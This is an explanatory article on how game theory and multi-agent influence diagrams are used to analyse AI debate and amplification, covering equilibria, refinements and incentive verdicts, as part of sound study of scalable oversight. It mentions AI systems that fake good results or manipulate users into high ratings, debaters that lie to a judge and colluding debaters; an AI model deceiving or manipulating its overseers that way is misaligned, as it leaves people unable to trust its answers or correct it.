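# Equilibrium selection in multi-agent influence diagrams of debate and amplification

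## Debate, amplification and the idea of an equilibrium

Debate and amplification are two methods for training artificial intelligence (AI) systems on questions whose answers people cannot check on their own. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI described both in 2018 papers. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, who picks a winner. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from several copies of an AI system, and a stronger system then learns to reproduce the result. Game theory, the study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, can be used to analyze what each participant has reason to do. The answer can depend on the definition of rational play and, if that definition allows several outcomes in the same game, on which outcome occurs.

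### Rewarding answers that people cannot check

Training an AI system requires a signal of how well it is doing. The rules provide one for Go, and a person can provide one for labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither works, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. People can't reliably judge a proposed economic policy by looking at it, and waiting years to see how the economy grows is too slow for training. The usual substitute is something people can measure, such as user satisfaction. A system that optimises hard enough for that measure may fake good results or manipulate users into giving it high ratings.

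The simplest scheme exposed to this problem uses a single adviser, and some experimenters call it consultancy. A system answers a question and earns a reward if a judge accepts the answer. This works well when a good answer is hard to find but easy to recognise, as with a completed sudoku. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) makes the same point using the complexity class NP, which contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. When a good answer is hard to recognise, the adviser's reward depends on what the judge finds convincing.

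Debate adds a second system that competes with the first. Both see the same question and state an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. Each system tries to maximise its own chance of winning. Irving and colleagues illustrated this with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice, the first system, proposes Alaska, and Bob, the second, proposes Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument to a point that the judge can settle, so the judge does not have to survey every consideration for and against the two places. The hope is that each side, trying to win, has picked the strongest line open to it.

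The proposal depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues called empirical, that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If it holds, they hoped, both systems try to tell the truth in all Nash equilibria of the game (a term defined below). OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a web page that accompanied the paper, describes a first test with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. With six random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater each declared a digit in advance and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The experimenters had assigned the roles, so the test measured whether the honest debater had an advantage with this judge, not whether a debater free to choose its answer would choose the true one.

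In amplification, a person gets help from copies of the current system, and there is no opponent. The person starts with a question too hard to answer alone, such as what the largest risks are in carrying out a hundred-page design, and poses a smaller question to one of the copies, which answers it. After a set number of these rounds, the person combines the replies into an answer to the original question. Christiano and colleagues trained the system to predict the answers that the person and the copies produced together. At first the system answers at random, so the person is effectively working alone. Once it has learned the easy answers, the person can use them to reach slightly harder ones, which the system then learns to predict. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person breaks up questions and combines the replies.

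Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The system learned almost as fast as one trained directly on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of solved questions. However, a hand-written program stood in for the person, and they acknowledge that this leaves open whether people can break up the questions that matter. The system learned only by imitation in these experiments. Christiano and colleagues expected that in many important applications it would instead maximise a reward set by the person and the copies of the system, which would raise the question of incentives for amplification too.

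### Drawing a scheme with one agent, then two

An influence diagram is a causal graph of a decision problem. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses such diagrams to compare proposals for safe AI. Squares represent decisions, diamonds represent utilities (the payoffs the decision-maker tries to maximize), and circles represent chance, which includes anything that follows a fixed rule. Solid arrows show influence. A dotted arrow into a square, called an information link, shows what the decision-maker observes before choosing.

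The single adviser needs four nodes:

Question ⇢ Answer → Judgement → Reward

Question is a circle, Answer is a square and Reward is a diamond. Judgement is a circle because we assume the judge responds to answers in a settled way, and a second solid arrow runs to it from Question. A fifth node, also a circle, represents the truth, with a dotted arrow to Answer because the adviser knows more than the judge. The difficulty is that no arrow runs from the truth to Judgement, so the truth can affect the reward only through the answer the adviser picks.

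For example, suppose every question has two candidate answers, one familiar-sounding and one surprising, and the familiar one is true half the time. The judge accepts familiar answers 80% of the time and surprising ones 40% of the time, whether or not they are true. The adviser's policy is its full rule for choosing an answer given what it observes. If the adviser always gives the true answer, the judge accepts 60% of its answers, the average of 80% and 40%, and the same holds if it always gives the false one. The judge accepts 40% if the adviser always gives the surprising answer and 80% if it always gives the familiar one. The adviser's best policy is therefore to always give the familiar answer, which is false half the time. Finding this policy is an ordinary optimisation problem, solved by calculating the expected reward of each policy and choosing the one with the highest.

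Now add a second system, an objector, which earns a reward when the judge rejects the answer. The drawing gains a square and a diamond, and it becomes a multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID. (Everitt and colleagues drew debate with two agents and amplification with one.) The objector has time to prepare against only one kind of answer, and it must choose which before it sees what the adviser says, so no dotted arrow joins the two squares. True answers fare as before. If the objector has prepared for familiar answers, it exposes the false ones, and the judge accepts those only 30% of the time instead of 80%. If it has prepared for surprising answers, acceptance of the false ones falls from 40% to 10%. The adviser's chance of acceptance is now:

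| Adviser's policy | Objector checks familiar answers | Objector checks surprising answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always true | 60% | 60% |
| Always familiar | 55% | 80% |
| Always surprising | 40% | 25% |
| Always false | 35% | 45% |

The adviser can no longer choose its best policy without considering the objector's. Telling the truth is best if the objector checks familiar answers, and giving the familiar answer is best if the objector checks surprising ones. The objector's best policy, in turn, is to check whichever kind of answer the adviser is likely to give falsely, so the two policies have to be solved for together. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*. A worker's best decision about whether to take a degree depends on how an employer's hiring algorithm treats degrees, and the best algorithm depends on which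 sorts of worker take them. They also describe the relevance graph, which is derived from the diagram and shows such dependences.

### Definitions of rational play

A solution concept is a rule that says which combinations of policies count as rational play. Five of them matter for debate and amplification.

A dominant strategy is a policy that does at least as well as any other policy, whatever the opponent does. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is dominant. Bidding higher could change the result only by making you win at a price above the item's worth to you, and bidding lower could change it only by making you lose an item you could have bought for less than that. Many games have no dominant strategies, and neither system has one in the table above.

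A Nash equilibrium is a weaker requirement. It is a combination of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. For example, everybody driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everybody driving on the left. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) calls such a combination self-countering, because each policy in it is a best reply to the others, and proves that every finite game has at least one if the players may randomise. In the table, a truthful adviser is in equilibrium with an objector that checks familiar answers, and also with one that checks surprising answers up to one time in five. At one in five, always giving the familiar answer earns the adviser 60%, the same as telling the truth, and above that rate the adviser does better by abandoning the truth. The adviser is truthful in every Nash equilibrium of this game, so the objector has no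 false answers to catch and is indifferent between its policies.

Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, gives the example of a firm deciding whether to enter a monopolist's market. If the newcomer stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 300. If it enters, the newcomer gets 40 and the incumbent 50 if the incumbent shares the market, or −10 and 0 if the incumbent starts a price war. It is a Nash equilibrium for the newcomer to stay out and the incumbent to fight any entry, because the threat keeps the newcomer out and the incumbent never has to act on it. If the newcomer did enter, however, the incumbent would get 50 less by fighting than by sharing. Entry is off the equilibrium path, meaning that it never happens when both firms follow their equilibrium policies, but the equilibrium still depends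 on how the incumbent would respond to it.

A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes this, because its policies must form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that can be solved separately, whether or not play reaches that part. In the market example, only entry followed by sharing qualifies. Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in 1965, according to David R. Henderson's Econlib entry on him, and Hammond and colleagues extended it to influence diagrams by working out which parts of a diagram can be solved separately. Subgame perfection rules out no equilibria in the example of the adviser and the objector, because neither choice can be solved without the other.

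Selten's later idea, trembling-hand perfection, does apply to them. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of games in which every agent takes every action by mistake with some small probability, as those probabilities shrink to zero. Wearing a seat belt makes no difference if other drivers never make mistakes, but it is better if there is any chance that they will. Similarly, suppose the truthful adviser occasionally gives a false answer by mistake, and that the falsehood is equally likely to be familiar or surprising. The objector then has a definite reason to check familiar answers, because catching a familiar falsehood cuts the judge's acceptance by 50 percentage points, while catching a surprising one cuts it by 30.

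Allowing for small mistakes, or trembles, can rule out choices that subgame perfection permits. In another of Rasmusen's examples, Smith chooses In or Out, and if he chooses In, Jones chooses Up or Down. Subgame perfection permits Smith to choose either, provided Jones would answer In with Up. With trembles, Smith must choose Out, because even the smallest chance that Jones picks Down by mistake gives In a lower expected payoff than Out, although In followed by Up would leave neither player worse off than Out.

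In a Stackelberg equilibrium the players are no longer on an equal footing: a leader commits to a policy first, and a follower sees it and best-responds. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, describe its use at Los Angeles airport, where police commit to a randomised schedule of checkpoints and dog patrols on the assumption that an attacker will watch before choosing a target. Commitment can be worth a good deal. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, works through this game, with player 1's payoff first in each cell:

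| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up is dominant for player 1, who gains an extra 1 from it in either column. Player 2 foresees this and plays Left, so the only Nash equilibrium gives each of them 1. If player 1 can commit to Down, player 2 does better with Right, and player 1 gets 2. Player 1 does better still by committing to a lottery with 49% on Up and 51% on Down. Player 2 still prefers Right, and player 1 expects 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. This expected payoff approaches 2.5 as the probability of Up approaches 50%. Announcing Down without committing to it achieves nothing, because player 1 would then play Up anyway.

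Conitzer's impression is that most game theorists would regard committing to a single action as a different game, with a different order of moves, rather than a different solution concept. For debate and amplification, the distinction is partly a choice of representation. Whoever fixes the judge's instructions and then trains systems against them is the leader, and one can represent this either by changing the diagram or by keeping the diagram and changing the solution concept. Either is acceptable as long as the analysis makes clear which was chosen.

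### What opposed rewards guarantee

Much of this variety disappears in a zero-sum game, a two-player game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Debate is zero-sum by design, and the game between the adviser and the objector is effectively zero-sum because their chances always add up to 100%. In any such game, each player's expected payoff is the same in every Nash equilibrium, and the first player's payoff is called the value of the game. Equilibrium policies are also interchangeable: combining one player's policy from one equilibrium with the other player's policy from another gives an equilibrium.

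*Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (2023) has a short proof. Write *u* for the first player's payoff, which the second player wants to make small, and let (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂) be two equilibria. The first player cannot gain by moving from *x*₁ to *x*₂ against *y*₁, and the second cannot gain by moving from *y*₂ to *y*₁ against *x*₂. Therefore

*u*(*x*₁, *y*₁) ≥ *u*(*x*₂, *y*₁) ≥ *u*(*x*₂, *y*₂).

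The same argument with the labels swapped gives

*u*(*x*₂, *y*₂) ≥ *u*(*x*₁, *y*₂) ≥ *u*(*x*₁, *y*₁).

Both chains can hold only if all four payoffs are equal, which proves the first fact. For the second, consider the pair (*x*₁, *y*₂). Against *y*₂, the first player can get at most *u*(*x*₂, *y*₂), and *x*₁ already gets that much. Likewise, the second player can do no better than *y*₂ against *x*₁. Neither player gains by switching strategies, so the pair is an equilibrium.

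The choice of solution concept also matters much less. Korzhyk and colleagues note that in finite two-player zero-sum games, the Nash and Stackelberg concepts give the same answer, as does the cautious rule of choosing the policy with the best worst case. Subgame perfect and trembling-hand perfect equilibria are Nash equilibria, so they have the same value. The adviser in the table gets 60% under all of these concepts.

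However, both facts are about the debaters' payoffs, which do not include the truth of the winning answer. If the judge tosses a coin whatever the debaters say, each debater wins half the time, every combination of policies is an equilibrium, and the answers can be all true or all false. The value is still unique, by the theorem, but it carries no information about honesty.

When players' rewards are not opposed, even the guarantees about payoffs fail in general. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gives an example that is in effect the driving problem with numbers, in which two players get 1 each if their choices match and −10 each if they do not. Matching on either option is an equilibrium. Each player tossing a coin is also an equilibrium, but it gives them −4.5 each on average, so the equilibria do not share a value. The policies are not interchangeable either, because if one player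 follows the first matching equilibrium and the other follows the second, they get −10 each. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that equilibrium policies stay interchangeable in a class of security games that are not zero-sum, but one cannot count on this without such a proof. A third player is enough to cause the same problems, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains, and a debate gains a third player as soon as the judge has a payoff of their own.

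Irving and colleagues kept debate strictly adversarial for a related reason. If both debaters were rewarded whenever both seemed honest, which sounds safer, they could collude on lies that agree with each other. Neither reason applies to amplification, because it does not set anyone's reward against anyone else's.

In the invented example, adding the objector raised the share of true answers from half to all under Nash equilibrium. Published arguments for debate have the same form. The steps are to fix a solution concept, find the equilibria, and compare what the judge ends up believing with what a single adviser would have told the judge. This leaves open whether debate that looks better than a single adviser under one solution concept would still look better under another, or at a different equilibrium of the same game.

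## How an incentive can depend on which equilibrium is played

An incentive verdict is a claim that an agent in a scheme has, or lacks, a reason to do something, such as "the adviser has no reason to mislead the judge". In a diagram with one agent, whether the claim is true depends only on the arrows and the numbers. With two or more agents, it also depends on the policies the other agents follow, so the same claim can be true in one equilibrium of a game and false in another.

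### Fixing the other agents' policies

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced MAIDs in 2001 as a compact way to represent games and find their equilibria. A MAID gives each chance node and utility node a probability distribution that depends on its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. It leaves the decision nodes blank. Each agent fills in its own with a decision rule π(*d* | *pa*), the probability that it takes action *d* when it observes *pa*. The probability of a complete outcome is then a product with one factor per node:

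Pr(outcome) = ∏ Pr(*v* | *pa*) × ∏ π(*d* | *pa*).

The first product runs over the chance and utility nodes and the second over the decisions. The factors in both have the same form, so a decision node with a fixed rule is mathematically a chance node. Hammond and colleagues use this step in their 2021 paper. If we fix the policies of every agent except one, the other agents' decision nodes become chance nodes, and we get a single-agent influence diagram. Any incentive we find in that diagram holds for those fixed policies. Another equilibrium gives these chance nodes different distributions, so the same incentive may not be present.

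Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, put numbers on the hiring game, which shows the effect. The worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and knows which. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and a degree costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2. The firm sees the degree but not the temperament. It gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, −1 for rejecting a hard worker and 0 for rejecting a lazy one. It therefore prefers to hire whenever the chance that the worker is hard-working is above one third. There are three kinds of Nash equilibrium:

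| Equilibrium | Who studies | Chance that the firm hires a graduate | Chance that it hires a non-graduate | Worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No degrees | Nobody | Any *q* from 0 to 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Some degrees | Half of the hard workers | 1 | 4/5 | 4 |
| All degrees | Everybody | 1 | Anything from 0 to 3/5 | 3.5 |

An instrumental control incentive is one way to define an agent's reason to influence a variable. The agent has this incentive if its payoff would change when its action stayed the same but the variable took the value it would have had under a different action. In the all-degrees equilibrium where the firm never hires non-graduates, a hard worker with a degree gets 4. If we keep the degree but swap in the rejection that would have followed from not studying, the payoff drops to −1, so the worker has an incentive to control the hiring decision. In the no-degrees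 equilibrium with *q* = 1, the firm hires everybody whatever they do, so the swap changes nothing and the worker has no such incentive. The diagram has the same link from the degree to the hiring decision in both cases, but with *q* = 1 the firm ignores what it observes.

In the no-degrees equilibrium with *q* = 0, nobody studies and everybody gets a job again. But the incentive is present, because a worker with a degree would not get the job. The two cases differ only in how the firm would treat a graduate. Since nobody graduates in either case, a complete record of what the two agents did would be the same in both.

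### Which decisions depend on which

Koller and Milch also gave a way to work out whose policies an agent needs to know. Decision B is strategically relevant to decision A if some rule for A is optimal under one combination of policies but stops being optimal when only the policy at B changes. (A further condition excludes cases in which A's agent could restore optimality by changing only what it would do in situations that never arise.)

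The arrows are enough to test for this. Attach an extra parent to B, standing for B's policy. Then ask whether that parent could still carry information about the payoffs that A affects, once we know A's action and everything A's agent observed. The standard test for this is d-separation, which finds the pairs of nodes in a graph that must be statistically independent given certain others. If the extra parent could carry information, B is "r-reachable" from A, and the relevance graph gets an arrow from A to B. (The 2023 paper draws these arrows the other way round.)

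In the hiring game, the arrows run both ways. The firm relies on the worker's policy because a degree is evidence of temperament only if hard-working and lazy workers behave differently.

The dependence can also go only one way. In an example from the 2021 paper, driverless taxi A and then driverless taxi B choose whether to stop at an expensive hotel or the cheap hotel next door. Guests of the expensive hotel tip more, but taxis at the same hotel compete for guests. B sees where A has stopped, so it can pick its best hotel without knowing A's policy, but A needs to know B's policy because its best hotel depends on how B will react.

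A MAID subgame is a part of the diagram that we can solve by itself. It must include every node that is r-reachable from any decision in it, so that nothing outside affects which rules are optimal. It must also include every node on a directed path between two of its members. Each way of fixing the outside nodes gives a separate game to solve. In the taxi example, B's decision forms a subgame that we solve twice, once for each hotel A might have chosen. We have to solve decisions together if they depend on each other in a loop, like the two in the hiring game. Merging each loop into a single node leaves a relevance graph without loops, so we can solve the game by working backwards through it.

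### Threats and mistakes

In a MAID, these are the subgames that subgame perfection refers to. The taxi example has three Nash equilibria without randomisation:

- A takes the expensive hotel, and B always goes wherever A is not.
- A takes the cheap hotel, because B always goes to the expensive one.
- A takes the expensive hotel, and B always goes to the cheap one.

Only the equilibrium in which B avoids A is subgame perfect. If A stopped at the expensive hotel, B would get 3 at the cheap hotel and only 2 by joining A, so B's policy of always going to the expensive hotel is an empty threat. Always going to the cheap hotel also fails, because B would do better at the expensive hotel if A were at the cheap one.

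In both excluded equilibria, B ignores where A has stopped, so A's choice has no effect on B's and A has no control incentive on it. In the subgame perfect equilibrium, the only one of the three Nash equilibria without an empty threat, B does respond to A's choice, and A has the incentive. An argument that A has no reason to try to influence B would therefore hold only in the two equilibria that involve empty threats.

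The same pattern appears in a deterrence game that *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) uses to review this field. A defender either commits to retaliate or bluffs, and an adversary sees which before deciding whether to attack. The adversary never attacks in one of the three Nash equilibria and always attacks in another. Its decision depends on the defender's choice only in the third, the subgame perfect equilibrium, where it attacks a defender who bluffs but not one who commits.

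Subgame perfection doesn't help when the decisions form a loop. In the cyber-war example from the 2021 paper, two governments' security agencies each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to launch a cyberattack. An agency that is attacked suffers damage, and suffers more if it holds back than if it attacks too. Both attacking is a Nash equilibrium. So is neither attacking, because attacking an agency that holds back gains nothing. Now suppose the other agency attacks by mistake with a small probability ε, and that attacking too would in that case reduce an agency's losses by Δ. Attacking is then better by εΔ on average, however small ε is, so the only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is for both to attack.

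Trembles can also rule out play that subgame perfection permits, as they did for Smith and Jones, and this can change an incentive verdict. Hammond and colleagues describe two warehouse robots in the 2023 paper. A picker collects orders, and it sometimes breaks things if it moves quickly. A patroller sees how fast the picker is moving and decides whether to patrol, which lets it repair breakages but may put it in the picker's way. Their expected payoffs, with the picker's first, are:

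| | Patroller patrols | Patroller stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Picker moves quickly | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Picker moves slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the picker moves quickly and the patroller patrols whatever the picker does. This equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because the patroller would do better to stay put after a slow move. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the patroller patrols only after a quick move. The picker then gets 2 at either speed, so it can move slowly in equilibrium. Trembling-hand perfection rules this out by allowing for mistakes by the patroller. The picker gains if the patroller sometimes fails to patrol after a quick move and loses if it sometimes patrols after a slow one, so moving quickly is strictly better. The picker therefore has a reason to hurry under trembling-hand perfection, but not under subgame perfection.

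### Why the diagram can have more subgames than the tree

Game theorists usually draw sequential games as trees, with a branch for every possible history. A subgame consists of one point in the tree and everything after it, and it may not separate points that a player cannot tell apart. The hiring game's tree has no subgame smaller than the whole, because the firm cannot tell a hard-working graduate from a lazy one.

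Suppose the firm now has a vacancy for which only the degree matters. The tree has the same shape as before and only the payoffs differ, so it still has no smaller subgames. In the diagram, however, the arrow from temperament to the firm's payoff disappears. The firm sees everything it cares about, so it can choose well without knowing the worker's policy, and its decision forms a subgame. Hammond and colleagues find three smaller subgames in the diagram, each of which can be solved for two settings of the nodes outside it.

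The diagram's extra subgames make subgame perfection stricter. Suppose the firm's payoffs are the same as before, with a degree in place of hard work: 3 for hiring a graduate, −2 for hiring a non-graduate, −1 for rejecting a graduate and 0 for rejecting a non-graduate. In one Nash equilibrium, the firm rejects everybody and nobody studies. This equilibrium is subgame perfect in the tree, because the tree has no smaller subgame in which to test the firm's policy. The diagram rules it out, because a firm faced with a graduate would get 3 by hiring and −1 by rejecting. The worker gets 0 in the excluded equilibrium and 3.5 on average in the one that remains.

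Hammond and colleagues proved in 2021 that every subgame perfect equilibrium of the diagram is also subgame perfect in the matching game tree, but the reverse can fail. Anyone who reports that a scheme is safe in every subgame perfect equilibrium therefore needs to say which representation they used. Nash and trembling-hand perfect equilibria are the same in both.

A debate whose judge is a player who wants to reach the truth resembles the original hiring game more than the variant. The judge cares about something it can't see, and what it should conclude from the debaters' statements depends on their policies. The judge's decision can't be solved separately in either representation, so subgame perfection does little to restrict how it might respond to statements that nobody makes in equilibrium.

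### Asking about every equilibrium, or some

The 2023 paper extends MAIDs to causal games, in which arrows stand for causal influence, so that one can ask what would happen if someone intervened. Its main device is a "mechanised" graph, which gives every original node a new parent that holds its mechanism. The mechanism is the decision rule for a decision node and the table of probabilities or payoffs for any other node. Arrows between the new nodes show which mechanisms an agent takes into account when it picks its rule. These arrows can form loops, as they do in the hiring game.

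A rationality relation specifies, for each setting of the other mechanisms, which decision rules the agent might choose. There may be several, because an agent can be indifferent between them. If each agent makes one decision and may choose any best reply, the combinations of decision rules that satisfy every relation are the Nash equilibria. Stricter relations give subgame perfect equilibria, and looser ones can describe agents that settle for a nearly optimal rule.

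The choice of relation even affects which arrows belong in the second layer. If the relation allows any best reply, the proportion of hard workers matters to the worker's rule. When no worker is ever lazy, a rule that has lazy workers do something foolish is still a best reply, because the situation never arises. If the relation requires the rule to be sensible in every situation, the proportion is irrelevant, because workers know their own temperament.

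Since a game may have several equilibria, the answer to a question about it is a set with one value for each. For example, Hammond and colleagues ask what payoff the worker can expect, given that the worker went to university. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the equilibria. They are the three kinds in the earlier table.
2. Drop those in which the observation could not have occurred. Nobody studies in the no-degrees equilibrium, so it goes.
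3. Work out the expected payoff in each that remains. In the some-degrees equilibrium only hard workers study and the firm hires all graduates, so the payoff is 5 − 1 = 4. In the all-degrees equilibrium the observation says nothing about temperament, and the payoff is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

The answer is the set {3.5, 4}. The worker gets at least 3.5 in every equilibrium consistent with the observation, exactly 3.5 in at least one, and 4 in at least one.

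The effect of an intervention also depends on whether the agents can adapt to it. If someone forces the worker to study after the firm has settled its policy, the worker's expected payoff is 3.5 in the equilibria where the firm hires all graduates. In the no-degrees equilibrium it is 5*q* − 1.5, which can be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. If the firm instead knows in advance that a fair lottery will decide who studies, degrees carry no information, so the firm hires everybody and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25, whichever equilibrium the agents would otherwise have played. For trained debaters, the corresponding difference is between replacing the judge after training and training again with the new judge.

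Hammond and colleagues propose using the same form to ask about incentives, namely whether a given agent has a given incentive on a given variable in at least one rational outcome. In the hiring game, the worker has a control incentive on the firm's decision in every Nash equilibrium except the no-degrees equilibria with *q* = 1.

Neither refinement removes the exception. The game has no smaller subgames, so subgame perfection rules nothing out. With trembles, the firm's best policy depends on who makes the mistakes. If hard and lazy workers study by mistake equally often, half of the accidental graduates are hard-working, and the firm should hire them. If lazy workers make the mistake three times as often, only a quarter are hard-working, and the firm should reject them. Trembling-hand perfection requires only that a policy be optimal under some pattern of small mistakes, so it permits both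 policies, and the incentive can be present or absent.

Hammond and colleagues get a single answer by averaging over equilibria in a simplified model of the British home insurance market, where the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, had proposed a ban on charging existing customers more than new ones. Before the ban, the proportion of customers who switch insurer is 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72%, depending on the equilibrium. After it, the proportion is 0% or 43.2%. With equal weight on each equilibrium, switching falls from 36% to 21.6%, and they count the regulator's prediction of less switching as confirmed. But this result depends heavily on the equal weights. Switching could fall by as much as 72 percentage points or rise by as much as 43.2, depending on which equilibrium the market starts from and which it moves to. All of these equilibria are trembling-hand perfect, so that refinement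 can't narrow the range further.

Later papers have treated the choice of equilibrium in different ways. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) includes a selection rule in the definition of the game, alongside the solution concept. The rule can reduce a set of answers to one, but that answer is only as well justified as the rule. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) keeps the multiple solutions, and each solution of the policy layer gives its own causal model. Its worked example is the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two people want to go out together but prefer different places.

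Hammond and colleagues also assume that all agents know the game's probabilities and payoffs, which is a strong assumption for debaters who are still learning what persuades a judge. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) extends the diagrams to agents with incomplete information who hold beliefs about one another's beliefs.

### What the arrows can prove

Influence diagrams appeal in large part because one can sometimes read incentives from the arrows without knowing any numbers. *MONA* (2025) does this for a method, also called MONA, that trains an AI agent to optimise one step at a time, with an overseer's approval replacing rewards from later steps. The analysis uses a theorem that Tom Everitt and others published in 2021: a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision,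 through the variable, to one of the agent's utilities. Such paths run through all later states and rewards for an ordinary agent, but only through those of the current step for a MONA agent.

A graph "admits" an incentive if some choice of probabilities and payoffs for that graph produces it. If there is no path, no such choice produces the incentive, and this half of the theorem matters most for MONA. A path shows only that the incentive is possible, since the actual probabilities and payoffs may not produce it. Relevance graphs have the same limitation, because an arrow means only that one decision matters to another for some probabilities and payoffs.

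With several agents, whether one agent has an incentive can depend on the other agents' policies. Fixing another agent's policy turns its decision node (a square) into a chance node (a circle) but leaves the arrows into and out of it in place. So if the diagram lacks the path that an incentive requires, the agent lacks that incentive in every equilibrium, under any solution concept that holds the others' policies fixed when the agent deviates. If such a path runs through another agent's decision, the incentive may be present in all, some or none of the equilibria, and one has to solve the game to find out which.

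Even the stronger half does not cover commitment. In the cyber-war example, no path runs from one agency's decision to the other's, so neither agency can affect the other's attack by changing its own action alone. But an agency that could publicly commit to a policy, as the leader does in a Stackelberg equilibrium, would influence the other's choice of policy. That influence runs through the second layer of the mechanised graph, so a test of the original arrows would miss it.

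Some single-agent results fail with more agents. For example, free information never harms an agent acting alone, because the agent can ignore it, but it can harm an agent when others know the agent has it. Suppose taxi B could not see where taxi A had stopped. In one equilibrium, B would have the expensive hotel to itself and A would take the cheap one. When A knows that B can see, A takes the expensive hotel and relies on B to go elsewhere. Being able to see leaves B worse off than in that equilibrium, but no worse off than in the one where A has the expensive hotel anyway.

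Hammond and colleagues leave a general theory of incentives in games to future work, and the single-decision theorem does not directly cover debaters who speak several times. Analysts can still apply it to one statement at a time, holding every other policy fixed, including the debater's own later ones. In a diagram of debate, a path runs from each statement through the judge's decision to the speaker's reward, so the graph admits an incentive to influence the judge, as it must in any scheme that rewards winning. Whether a debater does better by influencing the judge with true statements or false ones depends on how the opponent would reply and how the judge would respond to that reply, neither of which the graph determines.

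## Two debaters with opposed rewards

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two systems state their answers and then take turns arguing, up to a fixed number of statements. A human judge picks the winner by following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." After training, a system can give its answer without debating, because the purpose of the arguments was to shape which answers it learned to give.

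Two conventions keep debates short. A debater can win by exposing a single flaw in the opponent's argument, even if the opponent's other points are sound. A debater also loses by abandoning its line of argument. In the holiday example, Alice can't answer the case for Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii. Having debaters state their answers at the start also helps prevent switching. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the liar had to name a false digit in advance. When this requirement was dropped and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater's win rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4% with six pixels and from 85.2% to 59.7% with four.

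Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would be truthful in every Nash equilibrium if lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also hoped that training by self-play could find approximate equilibria, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) later turned the first hope into a definition of success, under which a protocol succeeds if every equilibrium leads the answering system to answer almost all questions correctly.

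In a game like chess, where players take turns and see the whole board, it is enough to talk about optimal play. Irving and colleagues used Nash equilibria instead for two reasons. First, they also considered debates with simultaneous statements, where a debater's best statement may depend on one it has not yet heard. Second, a neural network with limited capacity may fail to tell two different positions apart, and so play as if part of the board were hidden.

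### What the complexity theorem assumes

The main theoretical result about this game replaces the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alice argues that the answer to a question *q* is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. The number of statements determines which questions they can settle:

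- With no statements, the judge computes *H*(*q*) unaided, which covers the class P.
- If Alice makes one statement *x*, the answer is yes when some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) true. This is the class NP, and it corresponds to the single adviser.
- If Bob can reply with *y*, Alice wins only if she has an *x* that makes *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) true for every *y*.
- If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debaters can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

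The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. The proof takes two lines because a standard result in complexity theory puts every such problem in the form "there is an *x* such that for every *y* there is a *z*…".

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a long calculation. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes up to 16, when there are 6. She has to split her total, so she claims 4 primes from 1 to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second half. Alice claims 1 from 9 to 12 and 2 from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes the second half again. She then claims 1 prime in the pair 13 and 14 and 1 in the pair 15 and 16. Bob disputes the second pair, so Alice has to name one of its numbers as prime. She names 15, and the judge finds that it is 3 × 5. The judge only had to add small numbers and check whether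 15 is prime. If Alice had given the true total and split it correctly, Bob would have had no false count to dispute.

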